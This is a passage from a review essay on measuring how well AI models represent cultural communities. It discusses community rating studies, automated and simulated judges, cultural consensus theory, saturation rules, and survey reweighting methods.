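| Mismatch of text and image | The words and the picture showed different settings, identities or practices |
| Stereotyping | Pictures reduced a community to a few repeated images |
| Hallucination | The Xhosa dance became a food |

A fact-checker would catch the error about the dance and perhaps the one about sadza, but could miss omissions, because a story can leave out details without saying anything false. A test that counted local names and foods would give higher scores to stories that forced them in. Readers objected to these stories because the details didn't belong together or because there were too few.

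Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had made a similar argument about images in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They borrow the distinction between thin and thick description from anthropology and argue that most tests of cultural representation are thin. In their study, 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India wrote prompts about their own cultures, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and judged the resulting images. The researchers deliberately left "good representation" undefined so that participants could define it themselves.

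Participants commented on five things: whether the image was correct, whether anything expected was missing, whether details were specific to their part of the culture, whether the scene made social sense, and what the image implied about them. A picture of Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower is either right or wrong, and a simple scale can record that. A picture of people boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship, may look plausible to anyone who doesn't know that nobody does this. In a picture of a group of bearded Pakistani men, each man can look realistic while the group still repeats a stereotype held by foreigners.

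Some participants couldn't explain what bothered them and said only that an image had a "vibe". This is a reason to prefer conversation to checklists, because other members can often put the problem into words. However, thick evaluation is slow, and Qadri and colleagues concede that it doesn't scale well. They also studied only images, but the approach may work for text too, since readers in the African study raised several of the same complaints.

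Community members need to read a model's full answers even when they have already supplied the correct answers. In October 2026, Uzor and colleagues published a test of 296 questions about Igbo culture, drawn from community sources in southern Nigeria and checked by native speakers. They asked each question twice, once with four answer options and once without. A linguist who is a native Igbo speaker marked the open answers to 59 of the questions.

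| Model | Correct option chosen | Open answer fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 87.0% | 2.3% |

No other model got more than 4.5% of the open answers fully right. The multiple-choice version may have been too easy. One question is about a proverb on sharing first with the extended family, and one of the wrong options is to share in strictly equal portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject that without knowing the proverb. All eight models were well behind the best available when the study came out, so current models are more likely to show the gap between the formats than the low scores.

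*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected people's judgments of their ordinary use, whereas the studies discussed so far had people judge material prepared for a test. The pilot, published in August, had 26 American college students install a browser extension and use ChatGPT as usual for two weeks. When they chose to report a conversation, they shared the transcript, said what they had wanted, described how it went and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

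The 194 usable reports had an average rating of 4.19, but in 23.1% of them, the student's notes or rating showed that the conversation hadn't achieved its purpose. One student gave a 4 to a conversation with 16 follow-up prompts while noting that about a tenth of the information was wrong. Conversations with follow-ups failed more often than single exchanges (30% versus 12%).

The pilot didn't study culture, but a community could use the same software to find out where a model misunderstands its members. The students reported only conversations that they found worth reflecting on, and the researchers told them to leave out private ones, so the 23.1% is not ChatGPT's failure rate. This self-selection would be a bigger problem in a cultural assessment, where the missing private conversations might include most of those about marriage, faith and family quarrels.

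### Disagreement within the group

Members of a community often disagree, and their disagreement is sometimes the most useful result. In the Pakistani workshop held by Qadri and colleagues, one participant defended pictures of women in traditional clothes, saying that only a small minority dress otherwise. Another replied that one picture in four could show a woman from "a modern society". An average rating would have hidden this suggestion to vary the pictures. Participants also learned from each other. People from different regions described how they celebrate Nauroz, a festival that another participant had never heard of in Lahore or Karachi.

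Confident speakers can sway the rest of a group during discussion. Ochieng and colleagues collected everyone's scores before the groups met, then devoted one of the three sessions to stories on which the scores diverged. Representatives could keep or change their interpretations. In STELA, participants rated each reply before and after discussing it, and the other members couldn't see the second rating. Bergman and colleagues never asked a group to reach a consensus, so they don't call their process fully deliberative.

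Researchers can also remove disagreement from a test before giving it to a model. When native speakers didn't agree on an Igbo question, Uzor and colleagues changed or dropped it. This is sensible for a test that needs an answer key, but it leaves out matters on which Igbo people differ. The researchers also told models to answer as people from Imo State or Ebonyi State, and the scores differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. They suspect that models ignore regional differences. As they acknowledge, though, the correct option was the same for both states, so the test could not detect knowledge of those differences.

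A third possibility is to merge conflicting views into one set of criteria. One of Samiksha's partner organizations favored reassuring and perhaps slightly optimistic replies, while another wanted complete facts with references. Hamna and colleagues settled on clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and a balance of completeness and brevity. An optimistic reply might score high on helpfulness and low on accuracy, and the average would hide the organizations' disagreement. None of the four criteria directly covers the organizations' most distinctly cultural request, which was for replies that take the user's family and social situation into account.

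### Automated judges

Human judgments are expensive, so researchers often ask whether a language model could do the judging. Ochieng and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, score the same stories on the same scale. The table shows how closely members of each community agreed with one another and how well the models' scores correlated with the members' average. In both columns, 1 is a perfect score.

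| Community | Agreement among members | Correlation with the five judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luo | 0.60–0.63 | 0.82–0.89 |
| Hausa | 0.81 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Kikuyu | 0.60–0.63 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Xichangana | 0.33 | 0.39–0.51 |
| AmaXhosa | 0.60–0.63 | 0.26–0.40 |

The judges did very well for the Luo stories. For AmaXhosa, none of the correlations was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of tests. AmaXhosa members agreed with one another about as much as Luo members did, so disagreement among members doesn't explain this result.

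In the Xichangana case, the gap between the judges' and members' scores matters more than the low correlation. Members gave nearly all the stories low marks, averaging 24.5 out of 100, which left little variation for a judge to match. The judges scored the stories 35 to 45 points higher, perhaps because they missed the Brazilian usage that bothered readers in Mozambique. For Kikuyu stories, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 scored 14 to 16 points below the members, so applying the same correction to every community would make some scores worse.

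In Samiksha, automated judges agreed poorly with native speakers. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, rated replies from three models, as did GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M. The two automated judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only 0.13 with the native speakers' scores. In direct comparisons, the native speakers preferred the Chinese model Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. The correlations are low partly because the automated judges gave almost everything top marks. Still, the agreement between the two judges could have misled a researcher who had no human ratings.

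The Igbo study suggests that automated judges are more reliable on language quality than on cultural accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely with the linguist on the quality of the language (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on cultural accuracy (below 0.12), where it was much too lenient. Since one person did all the marking, some of the gap may reflect that person's strictness. But strictness alone is unlikely to explain it, because the same linguist agreed closely with the model on language, so the model probably also lacks knowledge of Igbo culture. The linguist gave every answer the same mark for cultural accuracy as for cultural richness, so these were probably a single judgment.

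### Simulated members

Yao and colleagues had language models play the community members themselves, using ordinary models, regional ones and others trained on cultural data. Describing a culture or a person's background in the prompt improved the match with the community's values, but the simulated members still matched the full sample less closely than random subsets of real participants did.

The simulated demographic groups also differed from each other less than the real ones did. Simulated members matched people aged 18 to 44 better than older people, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every country, the simulated members were closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves.

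This makes simulated members a poor substitute for real ones in a cultural assessment. One reason to hold an assessment is to find out which people a model represents inaccurately, and simulated members are least reliable for the people the model has the least information about. They could still help to test a questionnaire before real members see it.

### Who controls the test and its results

Participation ranges from scoring finished text to running the whole assessment. The table compares the studies, roughly in order of how much members decided.

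| Study | What members decided | What researchers decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ochieng and colleagues | Scores, and which details fitted | The subject, the stories and the scale |
| Bergman and colleagues | Ratings, reasons and some additional themes | The conversations and the wording of the rules |
| Uzor and colleagues | Whether questions and answers were right | The format and the marking criteria |
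| Yao and colleagues | Which situations to answer, and which values mattered in them | The list of situations |
| Hamna and colleagues | The questions and ratings, with topics suggested by organizations | The final criteria and the models |
| Qadri and colleagues | The prompts and what made an image good | How to group the comments |
| Ojewale and colleagues | Which conversations to share or delete, and what counted as success | The categories of failure |

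How much control a community should have over an evaluation depends on its purpose. If each community writes its own questions, researchers can't tell whether a lower score in one place reflects gaps in the model's knowledge or harder questions. Having members score finished text on a shared scale is adequate for checking an automated judge, as in the African study. It is weak evidence that a community helped decide how a model should behave, because members could respond only to what the researchers showed them.

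MonitrLLM lets people view and delete their reports at any time. Its software is also free, so a community could run the system on its own server and change the questions on the form. Ojewale and colleagues point out that this solves only the technical part of the problem of controlling the data. The community also needs clear ownership of the data and enough standing for someone to act on its findings.

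Without that standing, members of a community can be consulted but have no influence. In STELA, for example, members gave their reasons, but the researchers wrote the rules, and outside experts checked whether the wording was faithful to what members had said. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was not fully participatory, and they leave open how developers would put the rules into practice. Qadri and colleagues likewise leave to future work how thick evaluations should affect a model's design.

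Returning the results to members before publication would be a modest improvement, because they could correct any rule or category that misstates their view and check whether editing had removed their dissent. Hamna and colleagues plan something similar for later rounds of Samiksha, in which the organizations will review the topics, questions and criteria while the work is still under way. A developer that commissions an assessment could also agree beforehand to tell the cohort which findings it will act on, which it won't, and why.

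## What can be concluded from a small group

Suppose 20 members of a community read a model's advice on divorce and 14 reject it. Twenty people can be enough to show that the advice has a problem, and sometimes that members of the community share a view of it. They are rarely enough to show that about 70% of the community would reject it.

### Finding problems

One sound objection can establish that a problem exists. When an AmaXhosa reader pointed out that umxhentso is a dance and not a food, it didn't matter how many other readers had noticed the mistake. An objection about values is harder to check, but it shows that the advice can offend someone in the community, and the reader's reasons help others judge how serious the problem is.

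The size of the group matters more for problems that nobody mentions. If a share p of the community would notice a problem, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen members notices it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 20 people, the chance that at least one would notice a problem is 88% if 10% of the community would notice it, but only 33% if 2% would. Researchers may also want to hear an objection twice before relying on it. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) mentions a calculator for this. By its estimate, researchers need 29 people for an 80% chance of hearing a view at least twice if 10% of the population holds it.

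### Estimating a share

To estimate how many people in the community would reject the advice, a researcher needs a margin of error that works for small samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice:

center = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share observed in the group, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If 14 out of 20 people rejected the advice, the center is 0.668 and the margin is 0.187, so the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The community could be anywhere from almost evenly split to overwhelmingly opposed. If 140 out of 200 people had rejected the advice, the interval would be 63% to 76%. If none of the 20 had rejected it, the interval would be 0% to 16%, so a sizable minority of the community could still object.

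The interval is also reliable only if the researcher chose the 20 people at random. Most cohorts consist of volunteers and people whom the researchers or their contacts know. If one church supplied most of the group, the true share could easily lie outside the interval, and the researcher couldn't tell from the 20 answers. Having each person judge 40 pieces of advice would produce 800 judgments, but it wouldn't solve this problem because they would all come from the same 20 people.

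### Agreement as evidence of shared answers

Anthropologists also work with small groups, and some justify this mathematically. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, asked how an outsider can learn a community's answers to a set of questions without knowing which informants are well informed. Their solution, cultural consensus theory, uses the agreement between informants. Tennis players will mostly give the same answers about the rules of tennis because they know the game, while people who have never played will have to guess and so agree less. The people who agree most with the others therefore probably know the most.

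The theory defines a person's competence, D, as the probability of knowing the shared answer without guessing. If a question has L options, someone who doesn't know the answer has a 1/L chance of guessing it. Two people, i and j, both know the answer with probability DᵢDⱼ. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and their answers match with probability 1/L. The share of questions on which they match, M, should therefore be

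M = DᵢDⱼ + (1 − DᵢDⱼ)/L

Rearranging this corrects the agreement for guessing:

DᵢDⱼ = (L × M − 1) / (L − 1)

If two people give the same answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions, the product of their competences is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. If they are equally competent, each has a competence of about 0.77. If they agreed on 50% of the questions, the product would be zero, because two people guessing at random would agree that often.

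A single pair can't show who knows more, since 0.6 could also mean that one person knows everything and the other knows 60%. A third person resolves this. Suppose Amina and Bola agree on 86% of yes-or-no questions, Amina and Chidi on 74%, and Bola and Chidi on 77%. The corrected figures are 0.72, 0.48 and 0.54, and the only competences that produce all three are 0.8 for Amina, 0.9 for Bola and 0.6 for Chidi. Larger groups have more pairs than people, so software estimates the competences that fit best.

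The researcher then gives more weight to the answers of more competent people. For a yes-or-no question, each answer multiplies the odds in its favor by (1 + D)/(1 − D), which is 9 for Amina, 19 for Bola and 4 for Chidi. If Bola says the community would accept a piece of advice and the other two say it wouldn't, the odds that it wouldn't are 36 (9 × 4) to 19, a probability of 65%.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they calculated without the answer key correlated at 0.93 with the students' real scores, and the method recovered 39 of the 40 answers. It missed a question about who starred in *Spartacus* because most of the students believed the same wrong answer. The method finds what people agree on, including their shared mistakes. This limitation matters less for social norms, because they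 depend largely on what people agree they are.

### How many people the theory requires

Romney and colleagues also calculated how many people a researcher needs to ask. The table gives some of their results for identifying the shared answer to at least 95% of yes-or-no questions.

| Average competence | 95% confidence in each answer | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
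| 0.5 | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

These numbers are far below the thousand or more people in a national survey because the theory is used to infer a group's shared view, not the proportion of people who hold it. Suppose the 20 people who read the divorce advice have also answered many related questions, and their agreement implies a competence of 0.5 each. Each answer then multiplies the odds of the view it supports by 3. With 14 answers against the advice and 6 in favor, the odds that rejection is the shared view are 3⁸ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. The same 20 answers are too few to establish that at least half of the community would reject the advice.

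The near-certainty comes from assuming that a shared answer exists and that the six who disagree don't know it. If the community is really split 70 to 30, the calculation gives the same near-certainty, but the conclusion is wrong.

### Testing for a single shared culture

The theory assumes that one set of answers applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that each person's competence is the same across all the questions. To check whether the data fit, researchers put the corrected agreement between every pair of people in a table and use factor analysis to separate the table into patterns. The size of each pattern is its eigenvalue. If everyone draws on one set of answers, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, and nobody's estimated competence should be negative. The usual minimum ratio between the first two eigenvalues is 3 to 1, and *Food Salience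 and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* (2026) still uses it.

Data Weller collected in a Guatemalan town show both outcomes. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and noncontagious ones, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. The average competence was 0.82, and the method classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence. In another task, 23 people said which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" remedies, a distinction that many writers had treated as a shared belief in Latin America. The first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20% of the variation, and 11 people had negative scores. The remaining 12 didn't form a consistent group either. Anyone who marked models on the "correct" remedy would have been assuming a consensus that didn't exist in this town.

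Some results are borderline. In *What makes partnerships work?*, 80 people ranked 18 reasons why partnerships between academics and nonprofits succeed. The ratio was 2.96 and the average competence 0.49. Both fall just short of the minimums of 3 and 0.50, although the paper counts the minimums as barely met. But a ratio of 3 is not a sharp cutoff, so the result is best treated as weak evidence of a shared view.

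### When the theory fails

A group can pass the test and still contain a subgroup with its own views. Suppose 20 people answer 40 yes-or-no questions. They all agree on 36, but six of them give the opposite answers from the other 14 on the four questions about marriage. The first eigenvalue of their agreement table would be about 11 times the second, far above the minimum. Researchers using this method would take the majority's view of marriage as the shared one, and the six would appear slightly less competent.

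Researchers who suspect such a split can analyze the subgroups separately, as the Kiribati study did with urban and rural residents. Newer versions of the theory can also estimate more than one set of answers. Both approaches need enough people in each subgroup, which a cohort of 20 may not have. Romney and colleagues also advise against relying too heavily on the result for any single question, because they know of no way to prove that the question belongs with the others.

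Raters can agree out of habit as well as knowledge. Two people who know nothing about a community's norms but answer "acceptable" 90% of the time will match on 82% of questions. The formula then gives each of them a competence of 0.8, so raters who approve of nearly everything can look like experts. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the result with one based on covariance, a measure of agreement that this habit doesn't affect. Discussion causes a similar problem, because people who have talked about the questions no longer answer independently.

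The theory also doesn't apply to personal preferences. A woman who accepts divorce in a town where most people condemn it may know exactly what her neighbors think, so it makes no sense to call her less competent. The theory therefore suits questions about what a community expects better than questions about what its members personally value.

### Consensus among language models

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to language models in *Carefully Considering Culture*. They used 146 WVS questions on 12 subjects to compare people in ten countries with ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. For each country, they gave every model six prompts that named the country, which produced 60 sets of answers.

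They divided the countries by the probability that two randomly chosen residents belong to different ethnic groups. They classed Japan, Armenia, the Netherlands, Greece and Germany (1% to 17%) as single-culture, and the United States, Mexico, Malaysia, Colombia and Peru (49% to 66%) as multi-culture.

For each subject, the researchers estimated one set of consensus answers from the people and another from the models. The match in the table is the share of questions for which the two sets had the same answer after rounding. The extra agreement is the share of variation among the models that the first pattern explains, minus the same share among the people. A positive number means the models agreed with each other more than the people did.

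| Subject | Match, single-culture | Match, multi-culture | Extra agreement, single-culture | Extra agreement, multi-culture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corruption | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Religious values | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Science and technology | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Security | 0.37 | 0.77 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.31 | −0.03 |

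On corruption and religion, the models mostly reached the same consensus as people but agreed with each other more than people did. Pothugunta and Lalor call this consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models also agreed with each other more than people did, but their consensus often differed from people's.

Some of the extra agreement probably comes from the method. The survey asked people for their own views, while four of the six prompts asked how someone from the country would answer. A model that correctly identifies the typical answer should give it every time. The 60 sets of answers also come from only ten models, so they are not 60 independent informants. Exact matches are harder on the science questions, which use a ten-point scale, than on the corruption questions, which have four options.

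After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers found only one statistically significant difference between the two groups of countries, in the extra agreement on happiness and well-being. But the questions they list under that heading are about how often a respondent's family had gone without food, medicine or cash, or had felt unsafe at home, in the past year. People in a rich country may nearly all answer "never" because of their households' circumstances, without sharing any belief, so cultural consensus theory is a poor fit for this result. The study is more useful for showing that models can match a country's typical answer while understating how much its people disagree.

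Pothugunta and Lalor also analyzed people and models together and found that some models had higher competence scores than people on some subjects. They caution that a higher score means a model's answers are closer to the majority's, not that it has better cultural knowledge. A model will score higher than most of the people it imitates if it always gives the typical answer.

Simulated community members can pass the single-culture test easily. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) had two Qwen 2.5 models each play four people from each of 20 countries and judge 310 moral dilemmas. Every panel of four passed, with median ratios of 22 and 23 for the two models. The test was a reasonable check that the four characters hadn't become unrelated caricatures, but passing it isn't evidence of consensus in any of the countries, because all four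 members of a panel came from the same model and could share its errors.

### When recruitment can stop

Cultural consensus theory needs questions with fixed or very short answers. Researchers who instead ask people to explain what is wrong with a model's advice usually stop recruiting at saturation, the point where new participants add few or no new themes. *Saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to grounded theory, a method of building theories from interviews, and reports that researchers now define saturation in various ways or not at all.

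Guest and colleagues offer an explicit rule for when to stop recruiting. The researcher counts the different themes in the first four interviews, then counts the new themes in each later, overlapping pair. Recruitment can stop when a pair adds no more than 5% of the original number. In their invented example, the first four interviews produce 37 themes. Interviews 5 and 6 add seven more (19%), interviews 6 and 7 add four (11%), and interviews 7 and 8 add one (3%), so the researcher stops after eight interviews.

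They tested the rule by repeatedly drawing random samples from three completed studies. The table gives the median results for several versions of the 5% rule. The interview counts exclude the last two or three interviews, which only confirm that few new themes are appearing.

| Participants | Interviews needed | Share of the study's themes found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 African American men, on seeking health care | 6–7 | 78–83% |
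| 48 mothers in the United States, on medical research in pregnancy | 6–8 | 79–82% |
| 60 women in Kenya and South Africa, on HIV risk | 8–12 | 62–71% |

In the study that covered two countries, the rule would have stopped recruitment with about a third of the themes still missing. Waiting for two or three interviews in a row with no new themes raised the share of themes found only to between 69% and 76%. Guest and colleagues also cite a study of four sites in which fewer than 16 interviews were enough at each site, but finding the themes that connected the sites took 20 to 40. A researcher comparing communities should therefore apply the rule to each community separately.

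*Dialoguing with algorithms*, a 2026 study of how older adults with several illnesses use generative AI for health decisions, set a stricter rule before recruitment began. The researchers would stop after three interviews in a row with no new themes, which happened at the 16th participant. Setting the rule in advance prevents researchers from stopping when they like the results. But if 10% of such patients had another concern, there would be a 73% chance that none of three randomly chosen patients would mention it and a 19% chance that none of 16 would.

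Saturation also doesn't show how common a theme is, and it can occur early if the participants are too similar. All the readers of the African diabetes stories were under 45. Even if another 30-year-old had added nothing new, a 70-year-old who had lived with the disease for decades might have raised several new objections. Before stopping, a researcher should recruit a few people who differ from the group in ways that could matter, and continue if they bring up new themes.

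## Combining survey data and community judgments

Researchers who use both a large survey and a community cohort have to decide which to do first and whether to merge the two sets of numbers. Several studies have used the two in sequence or side by side, but merging the numbers is still mostly a proposal borrowed from other fields.

### Which to do first

A researcher who starts with the survey looks for questions on which a model's answers are far from the country's. She writes realistic requests on those subjects, has the model answer them, and asks a cohort to explain what is wrong with the replies. This focuses the cohort on likely problems, but its members never discuss anything the survey left out. Also, if she picks the 10 questions with the largest gaps out of 200, some will be there only because of noise in the model's answers, so she should measure those gaps again before asking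 anyone to explain them.

Starting with the cohort avoids the first problem. Suppose several members object that a model advises a woman considering divorce to see a lawyer before anyone has spoken to the two families. The researcher can turn the objection into a closed question (should a couple consult both families before divorcing?) and ask a large sample to find out how common the view is. This costs far more than reusing the WVS. The closed question may also omit the reason that made the objection interesting, so the cohort should see the wording before the survey goes out.

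The researcher can also run the survey and the community assessment at the same time and compare the results afterwards, so that neither influences the other. This works best if some people take part in both, because a difference between their survey answers and their judgments can't come from who took part. The drawback is that she may learn too late what she should have asked.

### PRISM and the gap between surveys and ratings

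Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected survey answers and judgments of models from the same people. In late 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated how much they wanted a chatbot to be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many on subjects that were important to their values or divided their communities, scored the replies, and rated their reasons for preferring one model.

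What people had said they wanted correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave after a conversation. The researchers suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may have caused this, so it doesn't show that the survey answers were wrong. It does mean that a researcher can't use one to predict the other without checking. (The survey asked about chatbots and not about divorce or religion, so PRISM is a forerunner of the combined designs more than an example of one.)

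PRISM also tests how much the choice of cohort matters. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from their American sample, let each group choose its favorite model, and calculated how well that model would suit everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups of 100 white people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than mixed groups of 100 did, but the white groups' choices left non-white people worse off. Even the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time, although they usually compared just four models.

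All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, and only the British and American samples roughly matched census demographics. The dataset was useful for later work mainly because it linked each person's ratings to their background and survey answers.

### Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) combined a survey with community judgments on a much larger scale, in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers, mostly at Meta, took four dimensions of values from earlier research, including the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and first tested them with about 200 people per country. Participants judged replies to ten everyday requests and could describe a better reply if none suited them. They also wrote ideal replies to four more requests. The researchers checked which values came up, including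 any outside the four dimensions, and found that the two axes of the map best separated people's preferences.

The polling company YouGov then recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each country. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose among four replies. For most requests, two replies leaned toward opposite ends of one axis of the map, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers scored a person's choices as 0 for traditional, 0.5 for balanced and 1 for secular-rational. On the other axis, they scored survival as 0, balanced as 0.5 and self-expression as 1.

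The five countries' scores were very similar. The map's axes separate countries well on survey questions about God and abortion, but did not when people chose replies to everyday requests. Zhang and colleagues think this is because most of their requests were not political. This similarity is a good reason not to assume that a country's position on the map predicts which replies its people will like.

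The other main finding is that people within each country differed widely, while 21 models did not. The models' English replies were almost all secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people had preference scores at least as high as the lowest model score on each axis.

The 41% doesn't measure how many people like what models write, because the main analysis excluded every choice of the ordinary Llama reply. Americans chose that reply 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Excluding these choices made sense for studying values, because the ordinary reply was usually a second self-expressive option. But it also removed most of the evidence that Americans were content with a typical model's answer.

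The exclusion also left little data on each person. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the map, or roughly seven per axis if they were evenly split, and a typical American was left with about three scored choices per axis. Someone choosing at random would often get a high or low score from three choices, so part of the spread between people is probably chance. The models' scores were steadier because they averaged over all the requests. The direction of the models' lean is more convincing than the contrast between varied people and uniform models.

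The study's most useful lesson for community assessment is that the replies people judge need to express different values. When researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time. A cohort that never sees a traditional reply can't show that it would prefer one. Asking a single model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. So a survey can help before anyone is recruited, by showing which differences the replies should include.

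Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's requests to test whether this matters for training. In one case, they tried to make Llama 3.3 more traditional. The trained model beat the untrained one in 53% of comparisons when it was trained on PRISM's original replies, and in 82% when it was trained on the more varied replies. A GPT-4o judge both chose the preferred replies and scored the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from a set of replies, but not what people want.

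The researchers then used varied replies to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people compared replies to each of 2,582 requests, so other researchers can study disagreement over the same replies. People explained their choices in 44% of the comparisons.

Recruitment was difficult even for a large company that paid $28 to $90 an hour. The researchers wanted raters who matched each country's users of generative AI in age, gender, ethnicity and education. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. In India, 69% of the raters were men. Raters needed some English because the instructions and explanations were in English, and this requirement probably kept out people with less schooling. The researchers ran a second round and selected a subset of 2,215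 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education.

### Local questions in Sri Lanka

International surveys may miss values that matter in one country. Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tried to fill that gap for Sri Lanka in *LKValues*. They chose questions from the WVS, Hofstede's questionnaire and the online Political Compass quiz, and added scenarios for 15 values that these sources did not cover. They then asked 205 volunteers about 51 values in an online survey in Sinhala, Tamil and English. They kept the 40 values that more than half of the respondents endorsed and built a 1,000-item test around them.

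Adding local questions to international ones is a good idea, but the source of the local values is a weakness. The researchers asked seven chatbots to suggest Sri Lankan values and then sorted the suggestions themselves. If chatbots overlook a value, a test built this way will probably omit it too, even though the test is meant to reveal such gaps. Interviews with a group of Sri Lankans would have been a better source. Five Sri Lankans from different backgrounds approved the questionnaire, but reviewers can easily miss values that a list leaves out.

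The 50% cutoff is also too precise for the sample. Muthugala and colleagues had aimed for 385 respondents, and they calculated margins of error at 85% confidence instead of the usual 95%. At 95% confidence, even a random sample of this size could not show whether seven of the values had majority support. The researchers kept four of these (equality, justice, spirituality and belonging) and dropped three (community, wealth and social standing).

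Some results reflect the questions more than Sri Lankans' views. Only 32% of respondents endorsed peace, while 91% endorsed nonviolence and 8% endorsed anti-corruption. In early trials, many people called "political freedom" unimportant when asked directly but supported it more strongly when a scenario described it. A small cohort could have caught such problems before the survey began.

In the finished test, a model must choose which of two statements about a situation is justifiable. The best model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, got 95% right. Training on Sri Lankan examples raised one small Qwen model's score from 61% to 86% but lowered that of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, from 73% to 57%. Telling models to apply Sri Lankan values instead of universal ones made little difference. Muthugala and colleagues say that many of the values are widely shared and that the test covers their use in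 Sri Lankan settings. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify where Sri Lankans differ from other people. The test also has no Tamil version, although the survey had one.

### Methods for merging the numbers

All of these studies kept survey answers and community judgments as separate results. Four statistical methods could go further.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Where researchers have used it |
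| --- | --- | --- |
| Poststratification | The cohort has the wrong mix of people | Population surveys; a simulation with raters of offensive tweets |
| Multilevel regression with poststratification | Some groups have very few members in the cohort | Opinion research; user feedback on language models |
| Survey-based prior with reduced weight | The cohort is small, but a related survey exists | Clinical trials, toxicology and environmental science |
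| Prediction-powered inference | Human ratings are few and automated ones are biased | Evaluation of language software |

Of the four methods, only weighting is established in research on cultural alignment, where researchers apply it to survey respondents, as Wightman and colleagues did with Europeans. Weighting a community cohort is a proposal, as are the other three methods.

### Reweighting a cohort

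Poststratification works for a cohort as it does for a survey. Suppose 14 of 20 members agree that a couple should consult both families before divorcing. Fifteen members are under 40, of whom 12 agree, and five are older, of whom two agree. If adults in the community are evenly split between the two age groups, the weighted estimate is

½ × 12/15 + ½ × 2/5 = 60%

instead of 70%. But half of that estimate now rests on five people. By a standard approximation, the weighted cohort is only as informative as 15 people chosen at random.

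*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to people who label offensive tweets. The researchers simulated a population in which half the people were more easily offended than the other half, then trained models on labels from six of the less easily offended and three of the others. Counting each of those three twice restored the balance. The models' probabilities then matched the population's about as closely as if the raters had been balanced from the start. For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, the correction helped only on tweets that people disagreed about. The simulation was a favorable test because the researchers knew which trait made raters differ, whereas in a real cohort nobody may have recorded the trait that matters.

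*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which used the method on web pages, states that the method assumes that the researcher knows the makeup of the target population and that, within each group, the sampled members represent those who were not sampled. The second assumption is hard to defend for a cohort. If all five older members came through one health clinic, giving them more weight would only increase the influence of that clinic's patients.

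The researcher also has to choose which population the weighted cohort should match. This could be all adults or, as the Community Alignment researchers wanted, chatbot users, and each choice answers a different question. Both require information about the cohort's members, which is why *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends collecting raters' background details along with their judgments.

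Ordinary poststratification breaks down when there are many groups. Dividing 150 people by age, gender, region and religion leaves some groups with one member and others with none. Multilevel regression with poststratification handles this by letting groups borrow from each other. A simplified version of the first step is

group's estimate = (n × group's own share + k × overall share) / (n + k)

where n is the number of members in the group, and k is larger when groups tend to be alike. Suppose a group has two members who both agree, the overall share is 60% and k is 10. The group's estimate is (2 × 100% + 10 × 60%)/12, or 67%, which is more believable than 100%. The full method uses a regression, so it can estimate the views of older rural women partly from those of other older people, other rural people and other women. The second step multiplies each group's estimate by the group's size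 in the population, adds up the results and divides by the total population.

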